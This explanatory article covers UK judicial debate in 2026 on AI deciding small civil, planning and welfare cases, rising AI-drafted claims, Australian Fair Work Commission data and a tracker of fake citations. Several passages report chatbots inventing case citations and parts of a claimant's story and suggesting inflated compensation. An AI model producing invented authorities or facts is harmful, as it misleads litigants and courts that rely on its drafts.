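# Lord Sales on AI-written claims in the UK courts and AI as a judge of simpler cases

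## The courts, the people who use them without lawyers, and what an AI decision would be

In November 2026 Lord Sales, the deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, raised the possibility of letting artificial intelligence decide some kinds of legal dispute, including small civil claims. At the time, other senior judges were warning that people who use AI to write and file claims would overwhelm the courts. Only weeks earlier, the judiciary of England and Wales had announced that AI may support a judge's decision but not replace it. Lord Sales's suggestion does not change the law, but it carries more weight than it would from an academic or a software company because he is the second most senior judge on the country's highest court.

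### Lord Sales, and what a judge's speech can do

Philip Sales became a barrister in 1985 and was appointed First Treasury Junior Counsel, the barrister who argues many of the government's most important civil cases, in 1997. He joined the High Court in 2008, the Court of Appeal in 2014 and the Supreme Court in 2019, according to his official Supreme Court biography, *Lord Sales*. The government announced his promotion to deputy president on 24 October 2025, and he succeeded Lord Hodge the following January. The deputy president works with the president, Lord Reed, to oversee the court's judicial work (*Appointment of the Deputy President of the Supreme Court*, UK government, 2025).

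A year earlier, in *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to the government's own lawyers, Sales (2025) had discussed automated decision-making by public bodies. Treasury counsel spend much of their time on cases in which an official makes a decision and a court then checks it, and one of the models he later floated for AI would work the same way.

Lord Sales made the November 2026 remarks at a conference on AI and the legal profession held at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, and Hilborne (2026), in *Sales*, reported them for the news site Legal Futures. Nobody has to follow them, because he made them in a speech. A ruling binds lower courts because judges have heard both sides of a real dispute and decided it. Lord Reed had been more sceptical in February. Botsford (2026), in *Supreme Court president raises alarm over AI deciding legal cases*, quotes him asking students whether they would trust the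 legal process if AI had decided against them in a dispute over a child. He suspected they would not. The two men may disagree less than this suggests, since a dispute over a child is very different from one over an unpaid bill, but the court has no single position.

Lord Sales was also not announcing government policy, which ministers set. Ministers said publicly in 2026 that the courts must keep up. The minister Sarah Sackman said the government could not let City law firms race ahead while the courts stayed "stuck in the analogue age" (Rose, 2026, *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister*). In June the deputy prime minister, David Lammy, had promised AI legal assistants for the Crown Courts, which try serious crimes, and AI tools for judges (Computer Weekly, 2026, *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week*). These appear to be meant to help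 the people who work in courts.

The judges of England and Wales have their own policy on AI, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued in October 2026. This policy, rather than any Act of Parliament about AI, is the most direct obstacle to the suggestion.

### How a small claim runs

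If a shop refuses to refund a customer who paid £800 for a washing machine that never worked, lawyers would call this a low-value civil dispute, meaning a non-criminal dispute over a small sum. In England and Wales, it goes to the county court, through a process many people still call the small claims court.

The customer names the shop on an online form and pays a fee that rises with the amount claimed. According to the government's guide, *Make a court claim for money*, the fee is £35 for a claim of up to £300, £70 for this one, and £455 for a claim between £5,000 and £10,000. People on low incomes can apply for help with the fee. The shop must then respond by a set date. If it ignores the claim, or accepts the debt and still does not pay, the customer can ask the court for a judgment without a hearing. So someone has to weigh one account against another mainly in disputed claims.

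For claims of £10,000 or less, both sides must try free mediation once the shop disputes the claim. A mediator from HM Courts and Tribunals Service, the agency that runs the courts, speaks to each side separately by telephone, for up to an hour in all, and looks for terms that both will accept. Any agreement is binding. A judge can penalise a party who does not attend, even by throwing out the case.

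If the call produces no agreement, the customer and the shop go before a judge, in a courtroom or in the judge's own room. Neither needs a lawyer. The hearing costs the customer another £85, according to the July 2025 scale in *Civil court fees (EX50)*. That brings the total to £155, which a customer who wins may get back. The judge rules the same day. This first ruling on a case, before any appeal or review, is called the first-instance decision. The loser has 21 days to appeal on the ground that the judge made a mistake, and the appeal costs £147. If the customer wins and the shop still doesn't pay, the customer has to go back to the court and pay another fee, which is £94 for a warrant that sends in bailiffs.

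Small claims in England and Wales are usually limited to £10,000, though a judge can take a complicated case out of the process even below that limit, as Which?'s *How to use the small claims court* explains. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own courts and procedures, with a limit of £5,000. Civil appeals from all three systems can reach the Supreme Court, but the small-claims process described above and the judiciary's policy on AI apply only in England and Wales.

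Tribunals sit alongside the courts and deal with particular subjects. Employment tribunals hear disputes between workers and employers. The First-tier Tribunal has separate chambers for matters such as social security, tax and immigration, and much of its work consists of appeals by people who think a public body has decided wrongly about them. A benefits appeal therefore reaches a tribunal judge with an official's decision already on file, while the washing-machine case reaches the county court with only two private parties' accounts of their dispute. The difference matters because Lord Sales mentioned welfare and planning decisions as well as small claims. Guy and Tomlinson (2026), in *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, describe record backlogs in the tribunals that handle administrative appeals.

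### What lawyers cost, and what a chatbot offers

For a long time, the cost of lawyers was a bigger obstacle to suing than the form and the £70 fee. Lord Briggs, another justice of the Supreme Court, reviewed the civil courts in 2016 and concluded that their main weakness was very poor access for people with small and moderate claims. In his speech *AI and Civil Justice*, Briggs (2026) recalled the two causes he had found: lawyers cost too much in proportion to the sums at stake, and people who sued risked having to pay the other side's lawyers too if they lost.

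The risk of having to pay the other side's legal costs matters mainly in larger claims. In the small claims process each side generally pays its own legal fees, win or lose, so the deterrent is the cost of hiring a lawyer. A customer who pays a solicitor £600 to recover £800 gains only £200. These costs limited the number of claims, though nobody designed them to, and they did so crudely, since they must have kept out people with good cases along with people who had none.

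Some people brought or defended cases without a lawyer, as litigants in person. Their difficulty was often less in being right than in putting a grievance into a form that a court and an opponent could answer. In 2016 Lord Briggs proposed an online court with automated help for this task. A pilot of online money claims followed in 2017. The committee that was to write rules for online proceedings did not exist until the 2020s and had issued no final rules by May 2026.

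By then a litigant with reasonable computer skills could type out what happened, in any order, and get back from a chatbot passable particulars of claim, the document that sets out the facts and legal basis of a case. Lord Briggs thinks the result may be worse than a lawyer's draft and may contain invented material, but is good enough to bring the case to court. The same chatbot also gives legal advice, as he found when he tried it. Chatbots are free or require a modest subscription. Defendants benefit too. According to Legal Futures, Sir Geoffrey Vos, then Master of the Rolls (the head of civil justice in England and Wales), told housing lawyers that AI could help tenants facing eviction turn incoherent complaints into whatever legal defence they contain.

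AI-written claims come from law firms as well as litigants in person. The term covers any claim whose documents a generative AI tool wholly or largely drafted, whether or not a lawyer took part. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026) reports that an AI-based firm approved by the Solicitors Regulation Authority has already won in court. Robert Buckland, a former Lord Chancellor, described the broader development as a change in the "economics of litigation" (quoted in So, 2026, *UK judges urged to apply costs regime to limit AI slop litigation*).

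A chatbot drafts a claim in seconds, Lord Briggs observes, but court staff and judges need vastly longer to read it and respond. He therefore expects a "tsunami" of small and medium claims. He rules out raising court fees to hold them back, citing the 2017 UNISON case, in which the Supreme Court struck down employment tribunal fees because they kept people from bringing claims. He also doubts that taxpayers will fund many more judges. If they do not, and fees cannot rise, the remaining place to look for savings is the work of judging.

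### From assistance to AI adjudication

An "AI judge" could mean anything from software that helps with clerical work to software that makes the final decision. In the most limited version, software summarises the papers, so the judge has less to read but still decides the case. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reported that the judiciary has run pilots in which AI produced summaries, transcripts and chronologies, and that it permits only approved tools with web access switched off.

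AI can also draft for the judge. In a 2025 tax case, Judge McNall of the First-tier Tribunal disclosed that he had used AI to help produce his decision. Under the October policy, a judge who uses AI material must review, verify and approve it, and remains fully accountable for the result.

Software might also propose a settlement. Lord Burnett, then Lord Chief Justice, forecast that computers that could predict case outcomes would lead more people to settle, according to Legal Futures' *Lord Chief Justice hails potential of big data and AI*. In the washing-machine case, such a program might show both sides that similar claims tend to end at about £600. That could be very persuasive, but either side could refuse, and the dispute would then go to a judge.

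In AI adjudication, the system itself decides the dispute. Its decision can be subject to human review, which means that a human judge can reconsider and overturn it. Lord Sales had this in mind when he spoke, in Hilborne's report, of AI as a "specialist first-instance decision-maker". The AI would read what the customer and the shop had sent in and order the shop to pay £800, and the shop could then take the case to a judge.

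The AI's decision could also be final, with no judge deciding the case afterwards. Lord Briggs guesses that the average taxpayer may be happy to let a robot settle a dispute over a second-hand kettle sold on eBay, which would be an example if the buyer and seller had no right of appeal. One possible basis for a final AI decision is the parties' consent. Lord Sales suggested that people might agree to have a class of dispute determined using AI. They would then have to waive, voluntarily and with enough information, any right to a human court they may have under the fair-hearing guarantee in article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Sir Geoffrey had asked in February when a person or business should be able to consent to a machine-made decision, and which decisions humans should always make, according to New Law Journal's *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (2026).

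Only these two forms of AI adjudication, with and without human review, are really in dispute. The October policy rules out both. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, it forbids using AI to determine the outcome of a case or to displace the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion.

The line between drafting and deciding is less firm than it appears in the policy. Lord Briggs imagines an AI that works through a whole case, reaches a result and writes the first draft of the judgment, while a judge approves the plan and checks the text. Formally, the judge has decided the case, but Lord Briggs doubts whether a litigant who expected a human judge would really have had one.

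"Human review" could also mean different things. If it worked as appeals do now, the losing side would have to show that the AI had made a mistake, and many of the AI's findings about whom to believe would probably stand. If the loser could demand a fresh hearing, a human judge would have to decide the case again whenever a loser asked.

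## What Lord Sales argued and which cases were meant

Most of Hilborne's 24 November 2026 report on the DAC Beachcroft conference concerns how young lawyers learn their work. AI adjudication takes up a few paragraphs near the end. Lord Sales approached it cautiously, saying there "may be contexts" in which experiments would be easier than in others. No full text of the speech is traceable and there is no other detailed press account, so this account of his reasoning relies on the passages Hilborne quotes or paraphrases.

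### The argument

Lord Sales started with article 6, the most obvious legal objection to an AI judge. He thought the case law already left some room for one, because people can waive their article 6 rights, and the European Court of Human Rights allows a specialist official or body that isn't a court to make a decision, as long as a court supervises it adequately.

He then imagined AI in the specialist's place. If a planning inspector can make a decision that a judge later checks, perhaps an AI system could too. This is an argument by analogy, and presumably all the Strasbourg cases concerned human decision-makers. Lord Sales claimed only that they suggest "an interesting possible model".

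If Lord Sales is right, some experiments with AI adjudication may be lawful. That doesn't show that AI would decide the cases well, or more cheaply than judges do, and Hilborne doesn't report him claiming that it would. Anyone arguing that the courts should adopt AI adjudication needs separate evidence on both points.

Lord Sales added that review by a human court protects people only if the humans can tell when the AI is wrong, and he believes the use of AI is weakening that ability.

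### Who spoke of a tsunami

This argument does not depend on the courts having too many claims, although most people would expect a judge to give that reason. The word "tsunami" comes from Lord Briggs, who used it in the title of his May 2026 speech. Briggs (2026) had also used it in April, when he said that waiting lists for trial were already growing before the new claims he foresaw had arrived.

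There is no traceable report of Lord Sales using the word "flood", or saying that AI-written claims are flooding the courts or soon will. He mentions neither a flood nor a backlog in Hilborne's account of his remarks on deciding cases.

The closest he seems to have come is a remark in the Guardian on 26 November that the court was growing "increasingly concerned" about AI. The article, which Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises, was about court cases affected by undisclosed AI use and other problems with AI tools. In it, the president of the Law Society complained that long AI-written documents were taking up judges' time. Lord Sales's main worry seems to have been different, since he went on to say that the greater long-term danger was people losing the ability to know whether the machine had got the answer wrong. That was also a theme of his DAC Beachcroft speech, and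 he may have made the remark there, though Bot Mutiny does not name the occasion.

No traceable source shows Lord Sales proposing AI adjudication as a remedy for a flood of claims. The argument that AI is flooding the courts and should therefore decide some of the cases combines Lord Briggs's forecast with Lord Sales's suggestion. Commentators have linked the two subjects. *AI and Justice*, an article by the law firm Wiggin on recent speeches by senior judges, has the subtitle "From a tsunami of claims to robot judges". The link is reasonable, and Lord Briggs comes close to making it himself, since he also regards some use of AI by the courts as "inevitable", according to *AI and the civil justice system*, an article by the law firm Burges Salmon.

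The two judges will soon be even easier to confuse. Lord Briggs will become president of the court in January 2027, when Lord Reed retires, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Lord Briggs confirmed as the next President of the Supreme Court* (2026). Lord Sales will then be his deputy.

### Which cases might go to AI

Lord Reed has said he is less interested in whether AI could replace judges than in whether it should be allowed to decide cases and, if so, which ones (Legal Futures, *Let AI help manage cases, says president of Supreme Court*). Lord Sales's suggestions partly answer this question. He gave no detailed examples in the passages that Hilborne reports, so the examples below are invented.

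Lord Sales suggested that parties might agree to have a particular class of dispute decided using AI. Suppose a flower wholesaler and the forty florists it supplies agree in their yearly contract that an AI system will settle any dispute about short or wilted deliveries worth less than £1,000. When a florist complains about a box of dead tulips, the system checks the delivery note and photographs and awards her £180. Both sides are businesses that expect to keep dealing with each other, so they may well prefer a quick decision to a hearing.

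"Determined using AI" is Hilborne's paraphrase, and it could also describe a human judge who relies on software. Lord Sales must have meant more than this, because he went straight on to discuss waiving the right to a human court. Parties would not need to waive that right if a human judge decided the case.

Agreement is less convincing when one side writes the terms. If the wholesaler were a phone company and the florists were its customers, the florists would accept the clause by ticking a box they had to tick to get a phone. Lord Sales spoke of a waiver that is voluntary and properly informed, and it is doubtful that theirs would qualify. Sir Geoffrey Vos has predicted that machine decisions will at first need the parties' agreement, and that acceptance will then "rapidly become automatic" because machines are so much quicker and cheaper, as Local Government Lawyer reported. If he is right,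 consent may protect people less as the practice spreads, because refusing would mean taking a slow and expensive route that hardly anyone else still used.

In Lord Sales's other model, an AI makes the first decision in regulatory, planning or welfare matters, and a human court can review it. For example, a homeowner might apply to put a room in his roof, and a neighbour might object that the new window would overlook her garden. If the AI compared the drawings with the council's planning policies and refused permission, it would give its reasons, and the homeowner could ask a judge to review the refusal. In a regulatory case, the AI might decide whether a food stall keeps its licence.

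In the roof example, the AI replaces a council officer and doesn't reduce any judge's work. Lord Sales's comparison with "specialist administrative decision-making" fits this reading. But lawyers use "first-instance" mainly for courts and tribunals, so he could also have meant that an official would still make the original decision and an AI would hear the appeal instead of a tribunal judge.

An AI that replaced officials might make decisions faster and so lead to more appeals to human judges, whereas an AI that replaced the tribunal would reduce those judges' work. The judiciary's October policy forbids replacing the tribunal judge with an AI. It probably doesn't apply to an AI that replaces a council officer, because it governs what judges do.

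Lord Sales called low-value civil disputes "another obvious possible field of experimentation". For example, a piano teacher might claim £240 from a family for six cancelled lessons. Both sides accept that their contract requires 24 hours' notice, and the family has kept its text messages. An AI system could compare the time of each message with the time of each lesson, find that two of the cancellations came too late, and order the family to pay £80.

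In Hilborne's account, Lord Sales did not say whether the family in a case like this would have agreed to the AI's decision beforehand or would have a right to take it to a judge. Either safeguard might answer the article 6 objection, but a party with neither could still complain of having had no human court, even in a "low-value" dispute over £80. Sir Geoffrey has proposed something milder for the same sort of claim. According to Legal Futures, he wants AI to drive the mediation built into the online money claims service, so that the parties get regular, logical proposals for a settlement. They could presumably turn these down.

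Lord Sales said "more serious criminal proceedings" were "plainly a very different matter". The word "more" leaves it unclear whether he would also exclude minor offences such as speeding. In the reported passages, he does not say whether AI could judge family disputes, employment claims or immigration appeals. His list is best read as a few starting points for an experiment, since it leaves out much of what courts and tribunals do.

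### What makes a case simple

Lord Sales is not on record as calling any of these cases simple, but others have used similar terms. Janes (2026) reported in June, in *Judge Says AI Could Be Used To Decide Simple Cases*, that the High Court judge Joanna Smith saw "definitely scope" for AI in straightforward cases such as traffic or parking disputes. Sir Geoffrey has spoken of "routine cases" and "run-of-the-mill legal questions", and elsewhere of "very minor decisions" such as extending a time limit by a few days.

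These descriptions don't all refer to the same cases. A case can be simple because little money is at stake, because the parties agree on most of the facts, because the rules are settled, or because it closely resembles thousands of earlier cases. An ordinary parking ticket may be simple in all these ways, which is perhaps why people use it as an example, but many other small cases are not.

The size of a claim doesn't show how hard it is to decide. Suppose a woman says she lent a friend £900 in cash, and he says it was a birthday present. Nobody else was there, and their messages mention only "the money". The law is easy, since he has to repay a loan and can keep a gift. But one of them is lying or mistaken, and the court has to decide which one. A judge in the small claims process can question them both, notice that an answer doesn't fit with a date, and ask again. An AI system that only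 read the documents would have very little evidence. One that could question the parties might do better, and human judges may not be especially good at spotting liars either.

Suppose a woman receives universal credit, the main benefit for people of working age on low incomes. The Department for Work and Pensions calculates it for each monthly assessment period and reduces it as her earnings rise. Her employer pays her on the last working day of the month. One month ends on a weekend, so she is paid early, and two months' wages fall in the same assessment period. Her benefit almost disappears. She and the department agree on the date and amount of every payment but disagree about how an intricate set of regulations treats the second wage.

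Most people would find this case hard and could not argue it without help. It may be easier for software than the £900 dispute, because the answer depends on texts and dates and nobody's honesty is in question. Yet the woman may need the money for her rent, so it would be odd to call the case minor.

The two reasons for starting with small cases are that mistakes would do little harm and that AI would make few of them. A low value supports only the first reason, and only roughly, since £900 is a great deal to someone without savings. Agreed facts and settled rules support the second. A scheme that chose cases by value alone would give AI the two friends' dispute, which may suit it badly, and might leave out larger claims that suit it better. Local Government Lawyer noted that Sir Geoffrey has cited a report by the French think tank Le Club des Juristes, which recommended considering algorithms,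 including AI, for compensation claims such as those for personal injury. A serious injury can be worth far more than £10,000, but courts often value injuries by comparing them with awards for similar ones, and software may be good at such comparisons.

If a single AI system decided repeated cases and misread the rule on early paydays, it would probably make the same mistake for everyone paid that way until somebody noticed. When many human judges read the same regulation, some may misread it while others get it right, and the disagreement gives lawyers a reason to appeal.

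It can also be hard to tell at the start which cases are simple. The £900 claim looks like an ordinary unpaid debt until the defence arrives. An AI scheme would need an equivalent of the judge's power to take a complicated case out of the small claims process. Either a person would have to read the papers first, which would reduce the time saved, or the software would have to identify cases it should not decide. A right to human review would catch some of the complicated cases that were missed, provided the losing parties knew about it and used it.

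### Who would be able to check the AI

Lord Sales's worry about review begins with how junior lawyers learn. In Hilborne's report, he describes them reading fifty cases and gradually getting a sense of which ones matter, or drafting a note and learning from a more experienced colleague's detailed criticism. During disclosure, when each side hands over relevant documents, they see how untidily facts emerge. They even learn from making bad arguments, because they find out what is wrong with them. This work looks mundane and is expensive, so a law firm that can give it to AI has a strong incentive to do so. Lord Sales warned that such a firm might improve its productivity this year but quietly fail to develop its own people for the next ten.

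He thinks the same could happen to judges. If machines do more and more of judges' research, analysis and writing, the judges' critical faculties "will atrophy". The courts might then insist that a human check every AI-generated judgment while removing the training that makes a person able to check it. He called this "not a sustainable model".

Most judges in England and Wales first spend years as barristers or solicitors, so a shortage of well-trained lawyers would eventually lead to a shortage of well-trained judges.

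AI adjudication could make matters worse. New judges presumably learn a good deal from small cases, where they have to run a hearing and decide between two witnesses without much help from lawyers. If AI decided those cases, the judge who reviewed its findings about the £900 might have heard very few disputes of that kind. The danger exists even without AI adjudication, because the October policy already relies on judges to verify the AI material they use, and a judge who has approved several hundred accurate summaries may well read the next one less closely.

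Lord Sales said that, "paradoxically", the answer may be to train some lawyers without AI. Legal education might have "protected parts" in which people must research, draft and reason for themselves. Law firms might choose a smaller group and invest much more heavily in them, so that they can later supervise increasingly capable AI tools. The same might apply to training judges. He accepted that this could be economically uncomfortable, because the profession might need far fewer lawyers for the same amount of work and have to spend more on training some of those who remained.

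His argument is based on how lawyers have learned until now, and Hilborne reports no measurements of any decline. It could be too pessimistic, since juniors may develop judgment by correcting AI drafts, as they now do when someone corrects theirs. But this seems unlikely to fully replace writing their own drafts, because correcting a draft well usually requires knowing how to write one. The warning also applies less to a short trial than to a permanent system, since most of the judges who would review AI decisions in the next few years learned law without AI.

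A firm that trains a lawyer slowly and without AI pays the whole cost, and a competitor can then hire her, so each firm has a reason to leave the training to others. Lord Sales does not address this problem with the remedy in the reported passages. If the courts need people who can check AI, the profession's regulators or the government may have to require the training or help pay for it.

### What was new in November 2026

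Lord Sales had been speaking about algorithms for seven years by then, and he sounded much more alarmed at first. In the Sir Henry Brooke lecture on 12 November 2019, he called for an expert commission to counter the "grave threats" that algorithms and AI pose, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sales calls for regulation of artificial intelligence*. He later published an article based on the lecture, *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law* (Sales, 2021). In the lecture, he said algorithms and AI could encode unspoken biases and nullify concepts such as fairness, justice and mercy. He also warned that code could gain a grip on people's thinking that "reduces human capacities". The worry about deskilling looks like a narrower version of this warning, applied to his own profession.

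His later lectures were about government. Inner Temple Library's *Lord Sales, Information Law and Automated Governance* (2023) lists a speech he gave in April that year. He delivered *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (Sales, 2025) at Singapore Management University in August 2025, and gave his lecture to the government's lawyers that November. Both 2025 lectures were about public law, which includes the rules by which courts control what public bodies do.

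His suggestion about planning and welfare decisions therefore builds on a subject he already knew well. Judging by his lecture subjects, the suggestion about consent was new for him, but not for the judiciary, since Sir Geoffrey had raised it in February.

Using AI to decide low-value civil disputes would be the bigger departure. When the piano teacher sues the family, no public body has made a decision for a court to review, so an AI that decided the case would be doing the court's own job.

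## What judges and case reports say about AI-written claims

Court staff and judges are the first to read AI-written claims, so they can notice a change well before statisticians measure it. But a judge sees only the papers that reach her own court, probably remembers the worst of them, and usually can't tell whether the person who filed them would have sued without a chatbot. Senior judges also tend to want more money for the courts, which gives them a reason to stress how busy the courts are. Case reports are selective too, since the people who compile them look for cases where something went wrong.

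### How Lord Briggs gets from chatbots to automated courts

Lord Briggs set out the argument most fully in his May 2026 speech. He began by observing that people without lawyers can now get a chatbot to write passable claims.

He then predicts that many more people will sue. The rest of the argument depends on this forecast, but he offers no count of claims to support it. In May he was still calling the tsunami "impending". The prediction is reasonable if the cost of lawyers was what kept people out of court, as his 2016 review concluded. But the customer with the broken washing machine still has to pay court fees and go through mediation and a hearing, so some people who could now write a claim in a minute will still not bother.

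A chatbot can draft a claim much faster than a court can deal with it. This is hard to dispute at present, since Lord Briggs says the courts have almost no help from AI in managing or deciding civil cases. It doesn't follow that an AI-written claim takes a judge longer than one the same person would have written by hand. But drafting speed matters because slow drafting used to limit how much judges had to read. Long documents took litigants a long time to write themselves, or meant paying a solicitor for more hours. With a chatbot, a litigant can answer every letter at length for free.

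Lord Briggs also says that ten years ago the civil courts took in about £100 million a year more than they spent, so extra claims might have paid for extra judges. He says that surplus vanished during the pandemic and has not come back. The courts therefore have no spare income to hire judges with, but not every additional claim necessarily loses money. If a shop ignores a claim and the customer gets judgment without a hearing, the £70 fee may cover the cost of the work. Disputed claims need a judge, so they are more likely to cost the courts more than they bring in.

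If fees no longer pay for more judges, taxpayers will have to. Lord Briggs doubts that they will, partly because the Ministry of Justice will probably spend any available money first on the backlog of criminal cases in the Crown Court. This is a political forecast, and it would be wrong if a government decided to spend more.

Lord Briggs concludes that the courts must automate their response to AI-written claims or be overwhelmed by them. He thinks software that merely helps judges, for example by summarising papers or checking drafts, will not raise their productivity by nearly enough. That view makes AI adjudication look like the only remaining option, although he leaves the choice to the public. It is also the least supported step in his argument. Testing it would require estimates of the number of extra claims and the time that assistance saves, and he gives neither.

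He does mention Brazil, which has a backlog of about 80 million cases and whose judges, according to a study he cites, average nine decisions per working day. Brazilian courts use AI to work faster, under rules that make judges who use commercial chatbots personally responsible for the result. Brazil's experience helps explain why an overloaded court would want AI, but it is not evidence that chatbots cause backlogs, since Brazil has struggled with its own for some years.

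Courts could also try to reduce how much judges have to read. Shortly before he succeeded Sir Geoffrey Vos as Master of the Rolls, Sir Colin Birss suggested a strict page limit on the document in which a litigant in person outlines the case, to help judges who were struggling with AI-drafted claims (Rose, 2026, *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case*). A page limit would not reduce the number of claims, but it would cost little, and litigants could easily use a chatbot to shorten their documents.

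### Better written, but not always better in law

Sir Geoffrey made a similar but broader forecast three months before Lord Briggs's speech. In February 2026 he told an audience at the Old Bailey that generative AI would dramatically increase the number of civil, family and tribunal claims, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Courts must prepare for a surge in AI-generated claims*. He also expected cases to become more complex, because a chatbot can turn a large collection of documents into an arguable claim at no cost.

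By August, Vos was describing the increase as a fact. In his Sydney lecture, *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, Vos (2026) called it "clear" that people were bringing more cases than before chatbots became widely available, but he gave no figures. He also said that "every litigant" now puts a legal problem to a chatbot before consulting a lawyer, and later softened this to "almost every", though he is very unlikely to have meant it as a measurement.

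He welcomed the increase, arguing that more cases mean better access to justice, even if the courts have to develop ways of using AI to process them. Lord Briggs agrees that AI could benefit people who could not otherwise sue, but only if the courts can decide the additional cases within a reasonable time.

Sir Geoffrey was also unusually positive about the quality of AI-written documents. His colleagues had found that many of the claims and written arguments that litigants in person produce with AI are generally better than those such litigants produced before. He said these documents need careful checking, as did the long ones that an earlier generation wrote unaided. The Times had reported the previous day that AI was encouraging a "kitchen sink" approach to employment claims, in which people include every complaint they can think of. Sir Geoffrey said he recognised the approach from his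 own practice as a lawyer, which had ended 17 years earlier.

Dame Victoria Sharp gave a less positive account around the time she was due to retire as president of the King's Bench Division, a large part of the High Court. The legal commentator Rozenberg reports in *Intelligence v Independence* that she said every jurisdiction, including her own courts, was experiencing a "boom in lengthy applications" from litigants in person and some poorly qualified advisers. Many are legally unsound, but a judge has to consider each one carefully. She said this was straining an already under-resourced system.

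Both judges may be right. Sir Geoffrey was comparing today's documents with what litigants in person used to write, while Dame Victoria was asking whether the applications had any basis in law. A chatbot can give a hopeless claim numbered paragraphs, correct grammar and a confident tone. This may add to a judge's work, because she may have to read a fluent complaint to the end to find that it contains no legal claim, when she might once have seen that within a page of a rambling one.

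Dame Victoria also warned about false evidence. Forging a chain of emails, a voicemail or a security camera clip used to take specialist skill, but an ordinary litigant may now be able to do it quickly on a phone. An opponent can also dismiss an honest person's genuine recording as AI-generated. In Rozenberg's report, she doesn't say how often either happens. The danger extends to small claims such as the piano teacher's dispute over cancelled lessons, which looked easy for a machine because the times on the family's text messages settled it. If the family had forged the messages, an AI system that read only the documents would probably have reached the wrong answer, and a human judge might have too.

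### An Australian tribunal that blames AI

The most detailed testimony comes from Justice Adam Hatcher, president of Australia's Fair Work Commission, the national tribunal for unfair dismissal and other workplace disputes. He has given figures for the tribunal's growing workload and said what he thinks caused the growth.

For years the Fair Work Commission received a little over 30,000 applications a year. The number rose to 40,190 in the year to June 2024 and 44,075 the year after, according to Dynamic Business, an Australian news site. The Commission's *Changes to processes, systems and information* (2026) reports 44,039 in the ten months to the end of April 2026. At that rate the full-year total would be nearly 53,000. Justice Hatcher told lawyers in May that the Commission's workload had grown by 75% in three years and that it also had to cut its budget by about 11%, according to QLS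 Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals ‘perfect storm’ as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026).

iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings* reports that in a February speech he said "the only reasonable inference" was that AI was the main cause. He had tested ChatGPT by asking it for help with a dismissal. In less than ten minutes it produced an application and a witness statement, invented parts of the story, and suggested that he could expect between $15,000 and $40,000 in compensation. He accepted that there were benefits. A worker who has just lost her job can learn within minutes that the Commission exists, what she would have to show, and that she has 21 days to apply. But ChatGPT can also make a weak case look stronger, and he said the Commission now found it harder to identify and dispose of such cases quickly.

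Hatcher (2026) explained the inference in *Exposure draft of the Commission's Guidance Note*. Dismissal claims used to rise and fall with the labour market, but they have stopped doing so in the past few years. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of popular AI tools. Commission staff and members also found AI-generated language in many of the applications.

This is good circumstantial evidence, but other causes are possible. AI-style language shows how someone wrote an application, but not why she decided to make one. The timing also weakens the case a little, because the largest annual jump, of nearly 10,000 applications, came in 2023–24, when chatbots were newer, weaker and presumably less widely used than they are now. The Commission has also become busier for reasons other than the number of applications. Its general manager lists several major cases about pay and working conditions,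 and about 1,400 rulings, required by an earlier court decision, on whether particular claims fell within its powers.

The Commission then paid for research on this question, which no court in the United Kingdom seems to have done. Consultants surveyed 408 applicants and 211 respondents, who are mostly employers, and interviewed 18 people. About 40% of the applicants had used generative AI to prepare or manage their case, according to HRD's *Fair Work Commission sets new rules for AI use in cases*, and most of those had used ChatGPT, often the free version. Commission members noticed signs of AI use by at least one side in 50% to 75% of their cases over six months.

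These figures allow a rough check on Justice Hatcher's inference. Suppose the Commission used to receive 100 applications and now receives 170. If 40% of the applicants use AI, that is 68 people, slightly fewer than the 70 extra applications. AI could then account for nearly all the growth only if hardly any of the 68 would have applied without it. For AI to account for more than half, at least 36 of them must have applied only because of it. That is possible, but many people who use ChatGPT to fill in a form would surely have applied anyway. The true share of AI users may be higher than 40%, since the researchers found that applicants are more willing to admit using AI when they think it won't count against them.

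Wolters Kluwer's *Beware of using AI when preparing FWC cases* (2026) summarises research on three ways AI might bring in people who would otherwise not have claimed. Chatbots make the paperwork less daunting, so fewer people give up before they apply. They make people more confident by giving them a plan and an estimate of their chances. They also direct workers who can't claim unfair dismissal, for example because they had not been in the job long enough, towards a general protections claim, which covers workers whose employers punished them for using their rights at work.

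The researchers distinguished people who check a chatbot's answers, and even ask it to argue against them, from people who accept its fluent answers. They found the second group more likely to bring weak claims and to expect too much money. The Fair Work Commission's *Use of AI in Commission cases* (2026) explains that since 20 October 2026 the Commission has required people to disclose when and how they used generative AI in their documents and to check the contents. If people comply, Australia will soon have much better evidence of AI use than judges' impressions of the writing style.

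Another Australian court, the Federal Court, assigned 861 proceedings involving people without lawyers to its judges in 2025–26, up from 477 a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026) notes that the court's figures don't link the increase to AI. Chatbots may well have contributed, but the totals alone don't show how much.

### A hundred fake citations

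British judges have written many rulings about AI-written documents that cite nonexistent cases. Lawyers cite earlier cases to support an argument, and chatbots sometimes invent them, with plausible names and reference numbers. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, announced on 28 October 2026 that his collection of such incidents had reached 100 entries.

Matthew Lee, a barrister at Doughty Street Chambers in London, knew of two or three of these cases in the United Kingdom when he wrote about the first in February 2025. His list had grown to 12 by that August, according to his chambers, and in a later article for Counsel magazine he put the number at 31 or more. Lee says he was wrong to expect that better technology would have largely solved the problem by now.

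Lee compiles the collection from decisions in which somebody raised a false citation or another apparent AI error. Some entries rest on a judge's finding or a litigant's admission, but others contain only a suspicion, which some of the people concerned dispute. Lee warns that an entry doesn't prove that anyone used AI or behaved dishonestly, and that 100 entries are not necessarily 100 separate judgments. By his provisional count, 64 involve litigants in person, including lawyers who represented themselves, and 18 involve lawyers or their staff. The rest are mixed or unclear.

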